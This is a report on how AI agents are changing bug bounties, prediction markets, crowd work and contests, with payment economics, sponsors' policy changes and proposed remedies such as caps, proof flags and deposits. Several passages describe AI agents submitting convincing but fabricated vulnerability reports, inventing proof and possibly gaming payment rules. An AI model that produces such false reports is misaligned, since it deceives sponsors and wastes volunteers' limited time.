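# Bug bounties, prediction markets, crowd work and contests when most participants are AI agents

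## How these platforms pay strangers, and what cheap agents change

Bug bounties, prediction markets, crowd-work sites and contests pay strangers for results instead of hours. A software maker offers money to anyone who finds a security flaw in its product. An exchange lets anyone bet on an election. A researcher buys a thousand survey answers, or a company offers a prize for the best forecast of its sales. In this report, the sponsor is whoever puts up the money or runs the market.

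These arrangements worked because an attempt took a person time, and few people spend an afternoon on work they expect the sponsor to reject. AI agents are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, alone or under a person's loose direction. With them, an attempt takes a person almost no time.

### Who pays, who checks and when money moves

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in a product. Suppose a researcher notices that a social site lets users hide code in their profile text, and that the code runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. The researcher writes down the steps that reproduce the flaw, explains what an attacker could do with it, and submits the report through a platform such as HackerOne, which handles reports and payments for many software makers. Analysts from the platform or the software maker then triage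 the report, which means checking whether it is real, new and important. According to HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide*, triage takes roughly two to four business days, the maker's own team needs another four to ten days to confirm the impact, and the bounty arrives about two weeks after submission. A second report of the same flaw earns nothing. At the code-hosting site GitHub, at least two security engineers must agree on the severity and the amount before the company pays. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in bounties for the year to June 2026, an average of about $970 a report, though the typical payment may be quite different.

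Traders in a prediction market buy shares in one answer to a question about the future instead of submitting work. In an example from Kalshi, one of the two largest such markets, a "Yes" share on another US government shutdown on 31 January 2026 costs 30 cents. It pays $1 if the shutdown happens and nothing if it doesn't. The winnings come from the traders on the other side. The platform charges a fee but takes no position of its own, as the brokerage Fidelity explains. Traders pay when they buy shares, and winners are paid when the platform declares the answer. Declaring the answer is usually a formality, but the law firm Steptoe describes a disputed case, a market on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at an event where she appeared on stage and may or may not have sung. Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, paid out on "Yes", while Kalshi froze trading and split the money at the last price.

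The best-known marketplace for crowd work was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in late 2005. It once had more than 500,000 workers signed up, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* by Kauffman (2026), who worked there full time. A buyer posted a small task, such as Amazon's example "Identify the car color in the photo," and paid in advance. A worker answered and received the money when the buyer approved the answer (Amazon, *How It Works*). If the buyer did nothing before a deadline, Amazon approved the answer automatically (Amazon, *Approving and rejecting work*). That default mattered because checking a label worth a few cents can easily cost more than the label. Survey answers were sold the same way, but they were harder to check because an opinion has no correct value.

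Contests pay by rank. In a typical machine-learning contest, an entrant might receive records of ten thousand house sales with prices and another thousand without, and submit predictions of the missing prices. Software compares the predictions with the true prices, which the organiser has kept back, and ranks each entry on a leaderboard. After the deadline, the organiser checks that the leading entries followed the rules and pays the top few. The entrant in fortieth place gets nothing, however good the work. Essay and design contests work the same way but use human judges, so each extra entry takes up more of the judges' time.

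### The entry threshold

The decision to take part comes down to three quantities. Write R for the reward, p for the chance that a submission earns it, and c for what the submission costs to make and send. On average, submitting pays when

pR > c, or equivalently p > c/R.

The ratio c/R is the entry threshold, the lowest chance of success at which a submission is worth its cost to the submitter. In a hypothetical contest with a $1,000 reward, a person who puts in $500 worth of time needs a 50% chance of success, while an agent run costing $2 needs only 0.2%, or one in 500.

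The $2 figure is plausible for a report that only looks like the result of a thorough search, though actually searching a large program thoroughly costs much more. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) calculate the cost of a run from the tokens (word fragments, the unit of billing) that a model reads and writes, plus the cost of its tools. They list Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, $2 covers reading 200,000 tokens, a fair amount of source code, and writing 40,000, a very long report. The cheaper Haiku 4.5 would read and write five times as much for the same money.

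The old threshold also screened reports for the sponsor without any written rule. If submitters judge their chances about right, a 50% threshold means that every report has at least an even chance of being real. A 0.2% threshold removes that guarantee. Average quality need not fall that far, because the threshold sets only the minimum chance at which a report is worth sending. A strong agent can raise the average even as the minimum falls. The volunteers behind curl, a free data-transfer tool, have seen both effects, with a wave of false reports in 2025 and then, as Willison (2026) relays, a deluge of mostly credible ones.

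The $500 that once paid for a single human attempt now pays for 250 agent runs. If each run has a 1% chance of finding a separate real flaw, the submitter can expect two or three rewards, worth about $2,500 in total. The sponsor can expect those two or three flaws and nearly 250 false reports, even if the submitter is honest.

In the formula, p is the chance as the submitter sees it. Stenberg (2025), curl's founder, suspects in *Death by a thousand slops* that many people who send in false reports sincerely think they are helping. Someone that overconfident will put p above even a high threshold. The chance also depends on rivals, because only the first report of a flaw earns money. The security company FireCompass says that of 150 reports its own agent filed, 38.7% duplicated somebody else's finding and sponsors accepted 12.7%. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, but 12.7%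 is more than sixty times the illustrative threshold for an agent, so an operator with that record has good reason to keep filing.

The formula works differently on the other platforms. A trader who buys the 30-cent share bears the loss if the bet is wrong, so the threshold on that share can't fall below 30% even if the software is free. In a contest scored by software, a hopeless entry costs the organiser almost nothing. Crowd work has the opposite problem from bug bounties, because p was always high. Buyers approve most plausible answers, so an agent that answers for a fraction of a cent will usually be paid, even when the buyer wanted a person's opinion.

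### What each real finding costs the sponsor

If each check takes an hour and the confirmed rate (the share of submitted reports that prove to be real security flaws) is 5%, the sponsor spends 20 hours on checks for every real flaw. At $100 an hour, also an illustrative figure, that costs the sponsor $2,000, twice the reward, and the submitter pays none of it.

Actual programmes are uncomfortably close to these numbers. The software company Elastic estimates in *Agents vs. agents* (2026) that a senior security engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. At curl, Stenberg put the share of 2025 reports confirmed as real flaws at about 5% as of early July, with three or four people each spending half an hour to three hours on every report. At those rates, each real flaw took the team between 30 and 240 hours, most of them worked by unpaid volunteers. The trouble is that false reports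 look convincing. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why sponsors reject bounty reports, describes maintainers losing hours to claims that sounded credible but were technically invalid. AI-written submissions that look competent but are false or empty are commonly called slop, a term that doesn't cover correct reports written by AI.

Bug bounties had low confirmed rates before language models. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2019* (2019) warned that sponsors who ran a bounty without a platform's filters could find that as few as 4% of reports were valid. HackerOne sells such filters, and even on its own platform, only 33% to 40% of reports were new, real flaws that the sponsor went on to fix. The number of reports has since grown. Elastic received over 1,390 in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together. If only 4% are valid, a sponsor can still manage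 fifty reports, but sorting through several thousand would be a full-time job.

Pesoli and colleagues treat validation as part of producing a finding, which seems right, because a submitter who skips it leaves the sponsor to do it. Economists were slow to account for this. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) adds two terms missing from the 2024 model of bounty markets it builds on: the cost to researchers of taking part under a platform's rules, and the cost to the sponsor of reading submissions. Leaving both out caused little error while submissions took human time and were therefore scarce.

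### Who the AI participants are

AI enters these platforms in three ways. Some agents act alone, from choosing a target to sending the report. Some people let an agent do the work and submit the output under their own name, perhaps after a glance. Others do the work themselves and use AI as an aid, for example to read unfamiliar code or tidy their English. Under the definition above, agents are the main participants when the first two groups together supply most of the submissions. Submissions from people who only use AI as an aid don't count toward that majority.

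Most published figures blur this distinction. Wordfence, a company that pays bounties for flaws in WordPress software, has asked researchers since November 2025 whether they used AI. Its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share of submissions involving some AI rose from 16% to about 66% by April 2026, but that share includes all three kinds. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says that nearly 90% of HackerOne's researchers use frontier models. Agents known to be acting alone were a tiny group when HackerOne reported on them in 2025. They had filed just over 560 valid reports, and SecurityBrief US gives their success rate as 49%, far higher than that of curl's human and AI-assisted reporters in the same year.

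Platforms can rarely tell one kind from another, because a sponsor receives only text from an account. Stenberg writes of "human slop", which differs from AI slop only in that nobody can immediately tell a machine made it, and adds that someone with a ruined reputation can open a new account the next week. Wordfence takes researchers at their word, and argues that they have no motive to lie because the pay is the same either way. A practitioner in HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can't Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* says that AI-generated reports are not difficult to identify. That may well be true of the prose, but recognising the style doesn't show who did the work, because a researcher who spent a week on a flaw and had a model write it up produces the same prose as someone who typed one prompt.

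Bots are no easier to tell from people in prediction markets. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) timed the orders of all 2.3 million wallets that traded on Polymarket between September 2025 and August 2026. About one wallet in 200 placed orders in every hour of at least one day, typically less than a minute apart. Those wallets made 63% of all trades, and 77% of the wallets had a username that somebody had chosen, a higher share than among traders overall.

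Current figures don't establish that AI agents are the main participants on any of these kinds of platform. Most bug bounty participants use AI in some way, but the figures don't show whether agents do most of the work. On Polymarket, automated programs make most of the trades but account for only 28% of the money traded. Bitquery's test counts any program that trades around the clock, including simple scripts that don't use a language model. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) give 30 September 2026 as the last day of Mechanical Turk, the best-known crowd work site, but the closure alone doesn't prove that agents had taken over the tasks. Contest leaderboards list names and scores, but don't show whether a person or an agent produced each entry.

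### Three views on what to do

Sponsors are already responding, without waiting for a count of the agents. Some would end rewards or admit only people. Curl stopped paying in January 2026, and Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April, as Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* recounts. Others would keep paying but raise c again through deposits, caps on submissions, or a signal requirement, which limits accounts that have no record of valid reports. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack that sponsors have options short of ending bounties, though he granted that open-source projects may find them harder to use. A third group would invite agents in or run them itself. Curl also asked Anthropic to scan its code and received a single automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, as Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* recounts.

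Ending rewards makes sense only if the rewards cause the flood of bad submissions, and Stenberg doubted that removing the money would stop it completely. New terms have to deter bad submissions without driving off good researchers, and still work when agents may game payment rules more than people did. Inviting agents in produces more real findings, which helps only if they can be checked and fixed quickly enough. Outside security, the camps disagree about what the sponsor is still buying: whether a contest ranking measures anyone's skill, whether a market price carries information when programs make most of the trades, and whether crowd work can still deliver human judgement.

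## The case for ending rewards or admitting only people

Sponsors who want fewer machine-made submissions differ in their reasons. Software makers who stop paying for security flaws mostly object to the work that false reports create, and would welcome a correct report from anyone. The organisers of some contests and surveys would reject an agent's entry however good it was, because they want to learn about people.

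### Daniel Stenberg's case against paying

Curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles, so a serious flaw in it would affect almost everyone. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes working 50-hour weeks on curl, plus late nights, and admits that he takes criticism of it personally. He did not oppose bounties in principle. He says the bounty program he closed in January 2026 had improved curl, and that it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws since April 2019.

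His announcement gives three "bad trends" as the reason. One is AI slop, and another is "humans doing worse than ever". He writes that even reports that weren't obvious slop had become worse, presumably because AI had misled their authors too. In *Death by a thousand slops*, he had counted only about a fifth of submissions as slop, at a time when some 95% had not turned out to be real security flaws, so most of the invalid reports were not ones he recognised as slop. The last trend is "the apparent will to poke holes rather than to help". He complains that some reporters present whatever they find as a critical vulnerability and argue for it at length, but rarely write a fix.

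Money is most directly relevant to that last complaint. Curl paid for security flaws but not for ordinary bugs, so reporters had a financial reason to argue that a bug was a security flaw. In March 2022, before the chatbot boom, someone reported that curl could get stuck in an endless loop when a server closed a connection partway through a message. Stenberg decided that this was an annoying bug and not a vulnerability, because it seriously affected only applications that already allowed transfers to run forever. The reporter disagreed. Both may have been sincere, but a reward gives people a reason to start and prolong such disputes. According to curl's new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, a bounty creates "too strong incentives" to invent problems in bad faith.

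A well-written report of an invented problem is slow to refute. On 28 December 2023 curl received a tidy report of a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The report included a proposed fix, and the reporter's account had a decent reputation. Within nineteen minutes Stenberg had read the code three times and found nothing. He asked where the overflow happened, received a series of made-up answers, and closed the report that afternoon. The case is a good example of the burden such reports create. It is weaker evidence that bounties attract them, because the code was experimental and the bounty didn't cover it, though the reporter may not have known that.

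Other volunteers face a similar workload problem. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimates in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. He estimates that each report takes two to eight hours of unbudgeted work. At that rate, a hundred reports would take one person five to twenty full working weeks. He adds that many of the people who send the reports can't answer follow-up questions about them.

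Readers kept suggesting that curl charge a small fee per report, which would raise the entry threshold without ending the bounty. Stenberg thought this worse than dropping the reward. Collecting money from people in many countries is complicated, and disputed charges and refunds would create more administration for a team trying to avoid it. A fee would also keep out some people with real findings. Still, he wrote that curl might have to charge one later anyway.

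His argument applies to work that only a person can check. Curl also accepts code changes from strangers, but he reports no comparable trouble with those, because about 200 automated test jobs screen each change before anyone spends time on it. He doesn't object to AI as such. In Elektroniktidningen's *cURL removes bug bounties*, he said he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

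### Other sponsors that stopped paying

Nextcloud tried stricter rules before it stopped paying for bug reports. By 13 April 2026 it already required reporters to reproduce a flaw themselves and prove it with screenshots. It also warned that it would close low-effort AI reports as spam and deduct ten reputation points. It still offered up to $10,000 for the worst flaws and $500 for minor ones. On 21 April Nextcloud announced that it had "discontinued" the rewards, and the next day it changed the wording to "temporarily suspended". In the final version, Nextcloud blames a large number of illegitimate AI-generated reports and says that payment may return once someone finds a reliable way to filter them. In an email to past reporters, it also said that the number of such reports made good ones hard to identify. A recipient posted the email under the name ph00lt0 in *Nextcloud stops bug bounty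 program due to increase of low-effort AI-generated reports*.

Google's decision shows that well-funded projects have this problem too. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through the bounty for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google attributed the pause to automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google too had tightened its rules first, in March. Researchers can still report weaknesses in the supply chain, meaning the systems that build and distribute the software, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Google promised an update in early 2027 and is meanwhile sending researchers to its other programmes, including one that pays for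 security improvements to the code.

Intel is a less certain case. In mid-September 2026 it replaced its bounty with a disclosure programme, which accepts reports of flaws but pays nothing for them. The bounty had paid from $500 to $100,000, with limits of $100,000 for critical hardware flaws, $30,000 for firmware (the software built into a device) and $10,000 for ordinary software. Antipov (2026) says in the headline of *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* that AI has destroyed the bug bounty, but acknowledges in the article that Intel gave no public reason and that nobody can yet tie the decision to AI. Downing (2026), in *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*, also found no explanation. Westphal (2026), in *Intel hat Belohnungsprogramm für Fund von Sicherheitslücken offenbar eingefroren*, writes that a flood of AI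 reports is conceivable as the cause but only speculation, that the change may be temporary, and that some of Intel's web pages still mentioned rewards.

Some projects stopped paying rewards because they lost their funding. The Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded pool that HackerOne runs, had covered rewards for several open-source projects. HackerOne paused it because AI had sped up reports of flaws beyond what maintainers could sort and fix, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). This left the volunteers behind Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, with no money for rewards. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* states that the project didn't make this decision and would reconsider if funding returned, so Node.js shouldn't be counted among the sponsors who think rewards do harm.

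### Would skilled researchers report flaws for nothing?

Stenberg believed that curl's best reporters would keep looking for flaws without pay. Joshua Rogers, who sent many good AI-assisted reports to open-source projects in 2025, agrees and would have ended the bounty long ago. He told Elektroniktidningen that the real incentive for finding a flaw in curl is fame, and that even the maximum reward of $10,000 isn't much to someone who can find a critical one.

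However, Rogers is a well-known researcher talking about a well-known program, and he recognises that others may see it differently. He says a reward that would buy lunch in Sweden can be a huge sum in a poor country. That helps to explain why small bounties attract so many hopeful reports. It also means that ending them would most hurt capable researchers who can't afford to work only for credit. Ending them would also hurt obscure software, because finding a flaw in it brings little fame.

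Intel has more to lose than curl. Intel says that 105 of the 231 vulnerabilities it addressed in 2020, or 45%, came through its bounty. Some of those researchers would surely have reported their findings anyway, but Intel's figures don't show how many. Examining a processor or its firmware can take months and special equipment, so it is harder to do as a hobby. Antipov saw 25 reports on the new channel's page by 29 September, about two weeks after the switch, but the count doesn't show whether any came from the people who used to earn the large rewards.

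The early signs at curl are better. By April 2026, with no reward offered, the share of its reports that proved real was back to 15 or 16%, according to figures relayed in heise's *Due to AI*. AI tools had improved in the meantime, so we can't tell from this whether unpaid researchers are as good as paid ones, but a famous project can still receive real findings without paying for them.

Worse, researchers might sell their findings to someone else. Brokers buy exploits, which are working code that uses a flaw to break in, and resell them to governments and other clients. They have advertised prices in the millions of dollars for attacks on phones. A researcher willing to sell to brokers was unlikely to choose curl's $10,000 anyway, so ending a bounty may change little for the most valuable flaws. The risk seems greater for flaws of moderate value, where a modest legal payment might have been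 enough to keep someone from selling to a broker. The accounts of curl, Nextcloud and Intel don't mention any researcher who sold a flaw elsewhere after the rewards stopped, but this is weak reassurance because buyers and sellers of exploits both keep quiet.

Ending payment also leaves other rewards in place, so a sponsor that stops paying can still attract spam. Nextcloud still offers public acknowledgement, reputation points and credit in its security notices. Rogers says good researchers want much the same things, and careless ones may want them too. If an agent run costs $2 and has a 1% chance of producing a valid report, the operator only has to value the credit for that report at $200 for the run to be worthwhile.

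### When only a person's entry will do

There is a case for admitting only people even when agents submit good work. The organisers of a mathematics olympiad already know the answers to the problems they set. They want to train pupils and find out which of them are good. A perfect script from an agent helps with neither, and it takes a medal from a pupil. Chess gives some reason to think human-only contests can last, since people still hold tournaments with engines banned, decades after computers began beating the best players.

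A survey has a similar purpose. Suppose a city asks 1,000 residents whether they would use a night bus, and 300 of the answers come from agents. Those answers may be sensible, and the total may be close to the truth, but the city has heard from only 700 residents. If it wanted a model's guess about the other 300, it could have asked the model directly for a few cents, so it has no reason to pay strangers to pass that guess on.

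A sponsor can decide whether it needs a human-only rule by asking whether it would still want the result if it learned that a machine had produced it. A software maker would still want the flaw, and a retailer running a contest for the best sales forecast would still want the forecast, but the olympiad and the city would not want their results. Some sponsors fall in between, such as a company that runs a programming contest partly for the code and partly to find people to hire. It may reasonably let entrants use AI if its employees do, but then it has to decide how much of the work must be the entrant's own.

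### Checking that a participant is a person

A human-only rule has to be enforced, and the available checks establish different things. An identity check asks for a photograph of a passport or driving licence and a live video of the holder's face. Software compares the two, and the platform looks for the same person among its existing accounts. This makes it harder for one party to run many accounts that pass as separate participants, known as Sybil accounts. It doesn't show who did the work, because a verified person can paste in an agent's answer. If a platform checks identity only before it pays, it will never check the people whose submissions it rejects, and in a bug bounty those people cause most of the trouble.

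Identity checks reduce participants' privacy. The platform or its contractor collects documents that thieves would want, and people may answer a survey about drug use or politics less frankly after showing a passport. Security researchers often work under pseudonyms, sometimes because a company has threatened them with legal action over an earlier report. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, and many of them live in the poorer countries where small online payments matter most.

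Supervision is the only one of these checks that lets the organiser see the work being done. In an exam hall, the organiser can supply the computers, cut off the internet and watch the room, but travel, visas and disability keep some people away. Remote supervision uses software to record the entrant's screen and camera, which is more intrusive at home and easier to defeat with a second device out of view. The expense of supervision is reasonable for a final with fifty contestants, but not for a survey that pays fifty cents. A search for security flaws may take weeks, which is too long to keep people in a hall. Some contests could hold an open round online and supervise only the final. An entrant who used an agent to qualify would probably do badly in the final, but would already have taken an honest entrant's place.

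Proof-of-personhood schemes try to show that an account belongs to a distinct human being without revealing which one. The best known, World, uses a device that photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code. If the code matches nobody already enrolled, the person receives a credential, which includes a secret number s stored on their phone. To join a site, the phone computes a tag

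t = H(s, site),

where H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The same person always produces the same tag on the same site, so a second account gives itself away. Tags from two different sites look unrelated, so the sites can't combine their records to follow someone around. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that convinces the site that s belongs to some enrolled person and discloses nothing else about them.

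The mathematics protects people from the sites they join, but they still have to trust whoever scans their eyes, and they can't replace an iris after a leak. Kenya suspended World's enrolment in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered a halt in 2024. People also need a scanning device nearby to enrol. Other schemes avoid biometrics. Some ask members to vouch for one another, which favours people with connections. Others hold gatherings everywhere at the same hour and give each attendee one token, since nobody can attend two at once, but this excludes anyone who has to work at that hour.

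People can still rent any of these credentials to someone who runs agents. But an operator who wants a thousand accounts must find a thousand people willing to do so, which costs far more than opening a thousand email addresses. That may not be enough to protect a survey, because even one rented credential can supply a false opinion. A bug bounty could gain more from requiring credentials, even though its sponsor doesn't care who finds a flaw. If each person had only one credential, a ban for submitting slop would also cover any new account they opened.

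## The case for paying on new terms

Most of the largest sponsors still pay for security flaws. They share Stenberg's complaint about bad reports but think different prices and entry rules can deal with it. Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, quotes Kara Sprague, who runs HackerOne: "Paying researchers for valid findings still works when they use AI." She thinks sponsors should pay less for the routine flaws that automated tools find easily and keep paying a varied crowd of researchers for the rest. HackerOne earns its money by running bounties for sponsors, so it would lose business if they all followed curl.

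Sophos, a security company that pays bounties rather than selling bounty programs, reaches much the same conclusion in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. Since December 2017 it has paid just under $600,000 for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports it received, or about 19%. Sophos was used to rejecting most reports long before agents arrived, which may be why the flood of reports alarms it less than it did the volunteers at curl.

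### Lower prices for easy flaws

GitHub split its bug bounty in two on 27 July 2026. Anyone can still report to the public programme, which now pays lower, fixed amounts. A separate invitation-only programme pays three to four times as much, and GitHub promises its members faster replies. To qualify, a researcher must have reported one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity flaws. The old public pay ranges below come from The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier*.

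| Severity | Public reward before | Public reward now | Invitation-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $617–$2,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $4,000–$10,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $10,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $20,000–$30,000+ | $10,000 | $30,000+ |

GitHub says it wants to reduce noise, but lower prices alone are a poor way to do that because they drive off careful people well before careless agents. For a medium flaw at the old minimum of $4,000, the entry threshold was 0.05% for the $2 agent run from earlier and 12.5% for the person who puts in $500 worth of time. The new price doubles these to 0.1% and 25%. The agent's operator will hardly notice, but the person now has to be right one time in four to break even. For a low-severity flaw, the person would lose money even if the finding were certain.

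They make more sense as a way to save money. If agents find ten times as many minor flaws, a sponsor that keeps its old prices owes ten times as much for them, even though it could probably have found many of them with its own tools. The invitation-only prices then give proven researchers a reason to stay, since the person's threshold for a medium flaw falls to about 7%.

Google made a similar trade in spring 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, the top Android reward rose from $1 million to $1.5 million, for taking over a Pixel phone's security chip without the owner doing anything and keeping control afterwards. The base reward for a memory error in Chrome is now $500, with more for flaws that attackers can easily reach and exploit. Researchers noticed that some Chrome rewards had shrunk to a tenth of their old size. After a surge of AI-driven submissions, Google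 also dropped two Chrome bonuses it had introduced the year before. It still expected to pay more in total in 2026 than its record $17.1 million in 2025.

Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* explains that Google is steering its bounties towards flaws that automated tools struggle to find. That category shrinks with every new model, so Google will have to keep revising its price list. Researchers seem to be moving in the intended direction. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties, though this is self-reported and they credit AI for the shift, not the price lists.

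OpenAI went the other way in November 2026 and raised its payouts. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. An exceptional critical finding can earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses. A higher reward lowers the entry threshold for everyone, so by itself it should attract more reports that are unlikely to be right. But OpenAI ties some of the extra money to quality. It multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report, and its five-tier loyalty scheme pays larger bonuses at the higher tiers. A vague report that happened to be right would earn little more than the base amount.

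### Limits on each account

GitHub's signal requirement should reduce slop more than its price cuts do. HackerOne calculates an account's signal as the average reputation it has earned per report, so every invalid report lowers it. Accounts below GitHub's minimum get up to four submissions in which to prove themselves. Unlike a price cut, this limit makes submissions scarce. An operator with 250 candidate reports can send only four from one account and will want to work out which four are best, so some of the checking moves back to the submitter.

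That holds only while accounts are hard to get. With 63 accounts, the same operator could send all 250 reports. If a new account costs *a* to set up, the limit adds only *a*/4 to the cost of each report, and *a* is practically zero when an account needs only an email address. The limit would be much stronger if each account required a credential tied to one person.

Operators can also farm a good record by reporting easy but real flaws first, or buy an account from somebody who has one. Bugcrowd, a rival of HackerOne, now permanently bans accounts for submission farming, according to Sophos. At GitHub, seven low-severity flaws would earn $1,750 at public prices and qualify their finder for the higher ones. GitHub would still learn of seven real flaws. Farming does harm only if the farmer then switches to slop, and even then the account's falling average should expose it fairly soon. A bought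 account is worse, because the buyer has no reputation of their own to lose.

These rules put newcomers at a disadvantage whether or not they did anything wrong. GitHub argues that four submissions are enough for a newcomer with a real finding to show some skill. That's true for someone who is right half the time, whose chance of failing all four times is one in 16. But the chance is 41% for someone who is right one time in five, which is about the share of reports that Sophos has paid for. Plenty of good researchers presumably started out at that level. Cosmos Labs, which develops blockchain software, has gone further and puts reports from trusted researchers first (Dataconomy, *AI flood drives surge in bogus crypto bug bounty reports*, 2026).

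Apple's limit also applies to researchers who already have a track record. In June 2026 it capped the number of reports that one researcher can have open at once and added a 30-day cool-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. The change became widely known in August, when the *Financial Times* wrote about Bynario, a seven-person security company. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), Bynario had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. It had sent Apple eight reports in 2025 and five more in 2026 before the limit stopped it from reporting a flaw that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Apple contacted Bynario after the newspaper got in touch. Apple says researchers can easily request a higher limit, so the delay may have been avoidable.

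Once a researcher reaches a cap on open reports, they can file a new one only when the sponsor closes an old one. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days. If each report stays open for the full 90 days and the cap is five (an illustrative number), a researcher can file about 20 reports a year, and a company that has found 50 real flaws needs two and a half years to report them all. Bynario's blocked flaw was a serious one, even though in theory the delay does less harm because researchers send their worst flaws first. The cap also hurts a strong agent much more than a weak one, since an operator whose reports are all worthless loses nothing by sending fewer.

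### Proof that is quick to check

Apple has a better method, which it calls Target Flags. It hides a value in a part of the system that an attacker can reach only by breaking a particular protection. A researcher who captures the value and includes it in the report has shown that the attack works, and Apple's engineers can confirm this quickly. False reports then have almost no chance of succeeding, so it no longer matters how easy they are to write. An unknown researcher who finds a real flaw has as good a chance as a well-known laboratory.

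Flags also soften Apple's penalties. Under its guidelines, Apple can ignore submissions for 180 days from someone who repeatedly sends unproven reports, and more than two such pauses can lead to permanent removal. But Apple will still look at a paused researcher's report if it contains a captured flag. It also pays for reports with flags before the fix is ready, while other researchers have to wait. But flags don't exist for every kind of flaw. For example, a mistake that lets one customer of a shop see another's invoices may not involve any protected place to hide a flag.

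Other sponsors ask for looser proof. Google now prefers a short Chrome report that contains little more than a file to reproduce the bug, because AI has made long write-ups effortless. In *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), Mozilla promised higher standards of quality and novelty for Firefox reports. An agent can also invent proof if all it has to provide is a convincing description or a script that someone has to read. Sophos describes one report so vivid that its engineers spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce the bug before they found that the report was entirely made up.

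Sophos also admits that requiring stricter proof creates a problem, which the other sponsors mention less. Bounty rules have traditionally told researchers to stop as soon as they have some sign of a flaw, so that they don't look through customers' data. A sponsor that demands proof of real damage is asking them to go further into its systems. Sophos suggests giving trusted researchers a controlled way to do this, which again favours people who already have a track record.

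### Deposits

A deposit makes failure expensive again. Suppose the submitter puts down D, gets it back if the report is valid, and loses it otherwise. With probability p the submitter earns R, with probability 1 − p they lose D, and either way they spend c. On average, submitting pays when

pR − (1 − p)D − c > 0.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(R + D) > c + D, so the entry threshold becomes

p > (c + D)/(R + D).

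With a $1,000 reward, a $2 agent run and a $50 deposit, an agent's report breaks even at a 52/1,050, or about 5%, chance of being accepted, compared with 0.2% without the deposit. For a person who spends $500 worth of time, the threshold rises only from 50% to about 52%. Cutting the reward would deter the person more than the agent, which is why deposits look attractive in theory. Deposits also work against Sybil accounts, because 250 reports require 250 deposits however many accounts send them.

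Deposits also offset some of the sponsor's costs. In the earlier example, where 5% of reports were confirmed, the sponsor spent $2,000 on 20 checks to find one real flaw. With a $50 deposit on each report, the sponsor would keep $950 from the 19 false ones, nearly half of what it spent on checks.

Small deposits deter only the submissions least likely to be accepted. The sponsor would have to ask for a $996 deposit, almost as much as the reward, to raise the $2 agent's threshold back to 50%. An operator with FireCompass's 12.7% acceptance rate would make money on a $1,000 reward if the deposit were below about $143.

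In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Bram Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, proposes a deposit of around $100, with refunds for anyone who made an earnest mistake. Without those refunds, a $100 deposit would put the agent's threshold at about 9%. If the sponsor refunded four rejected reports in five, the expected loss on a rejected report would fall to $20 and the threshold to about 2%. The refunds protect honest beginners, but agents are rather good at passing off bad reports as earnest mistakes. Cohen expects arguments about who qualifies, and would switch to a plain fee if there were too many.

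Most of the platforms that already charge a deposit are in cryptocurrency, where researchers have digital wallets and the sponsor avoids much of the payment administration that put Stenberg off. Code4rena's *Bounties* sets the deposit at 25 USDC (about $25 in digital currency), which Code4rena keeps if the report is invalid. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* lets each sponsor choose the amount and gives $100 as an example. Cantina returns the deposit for honest errors but keeps it for spam, low-effort AI reports and deliberately exaggerated severity.

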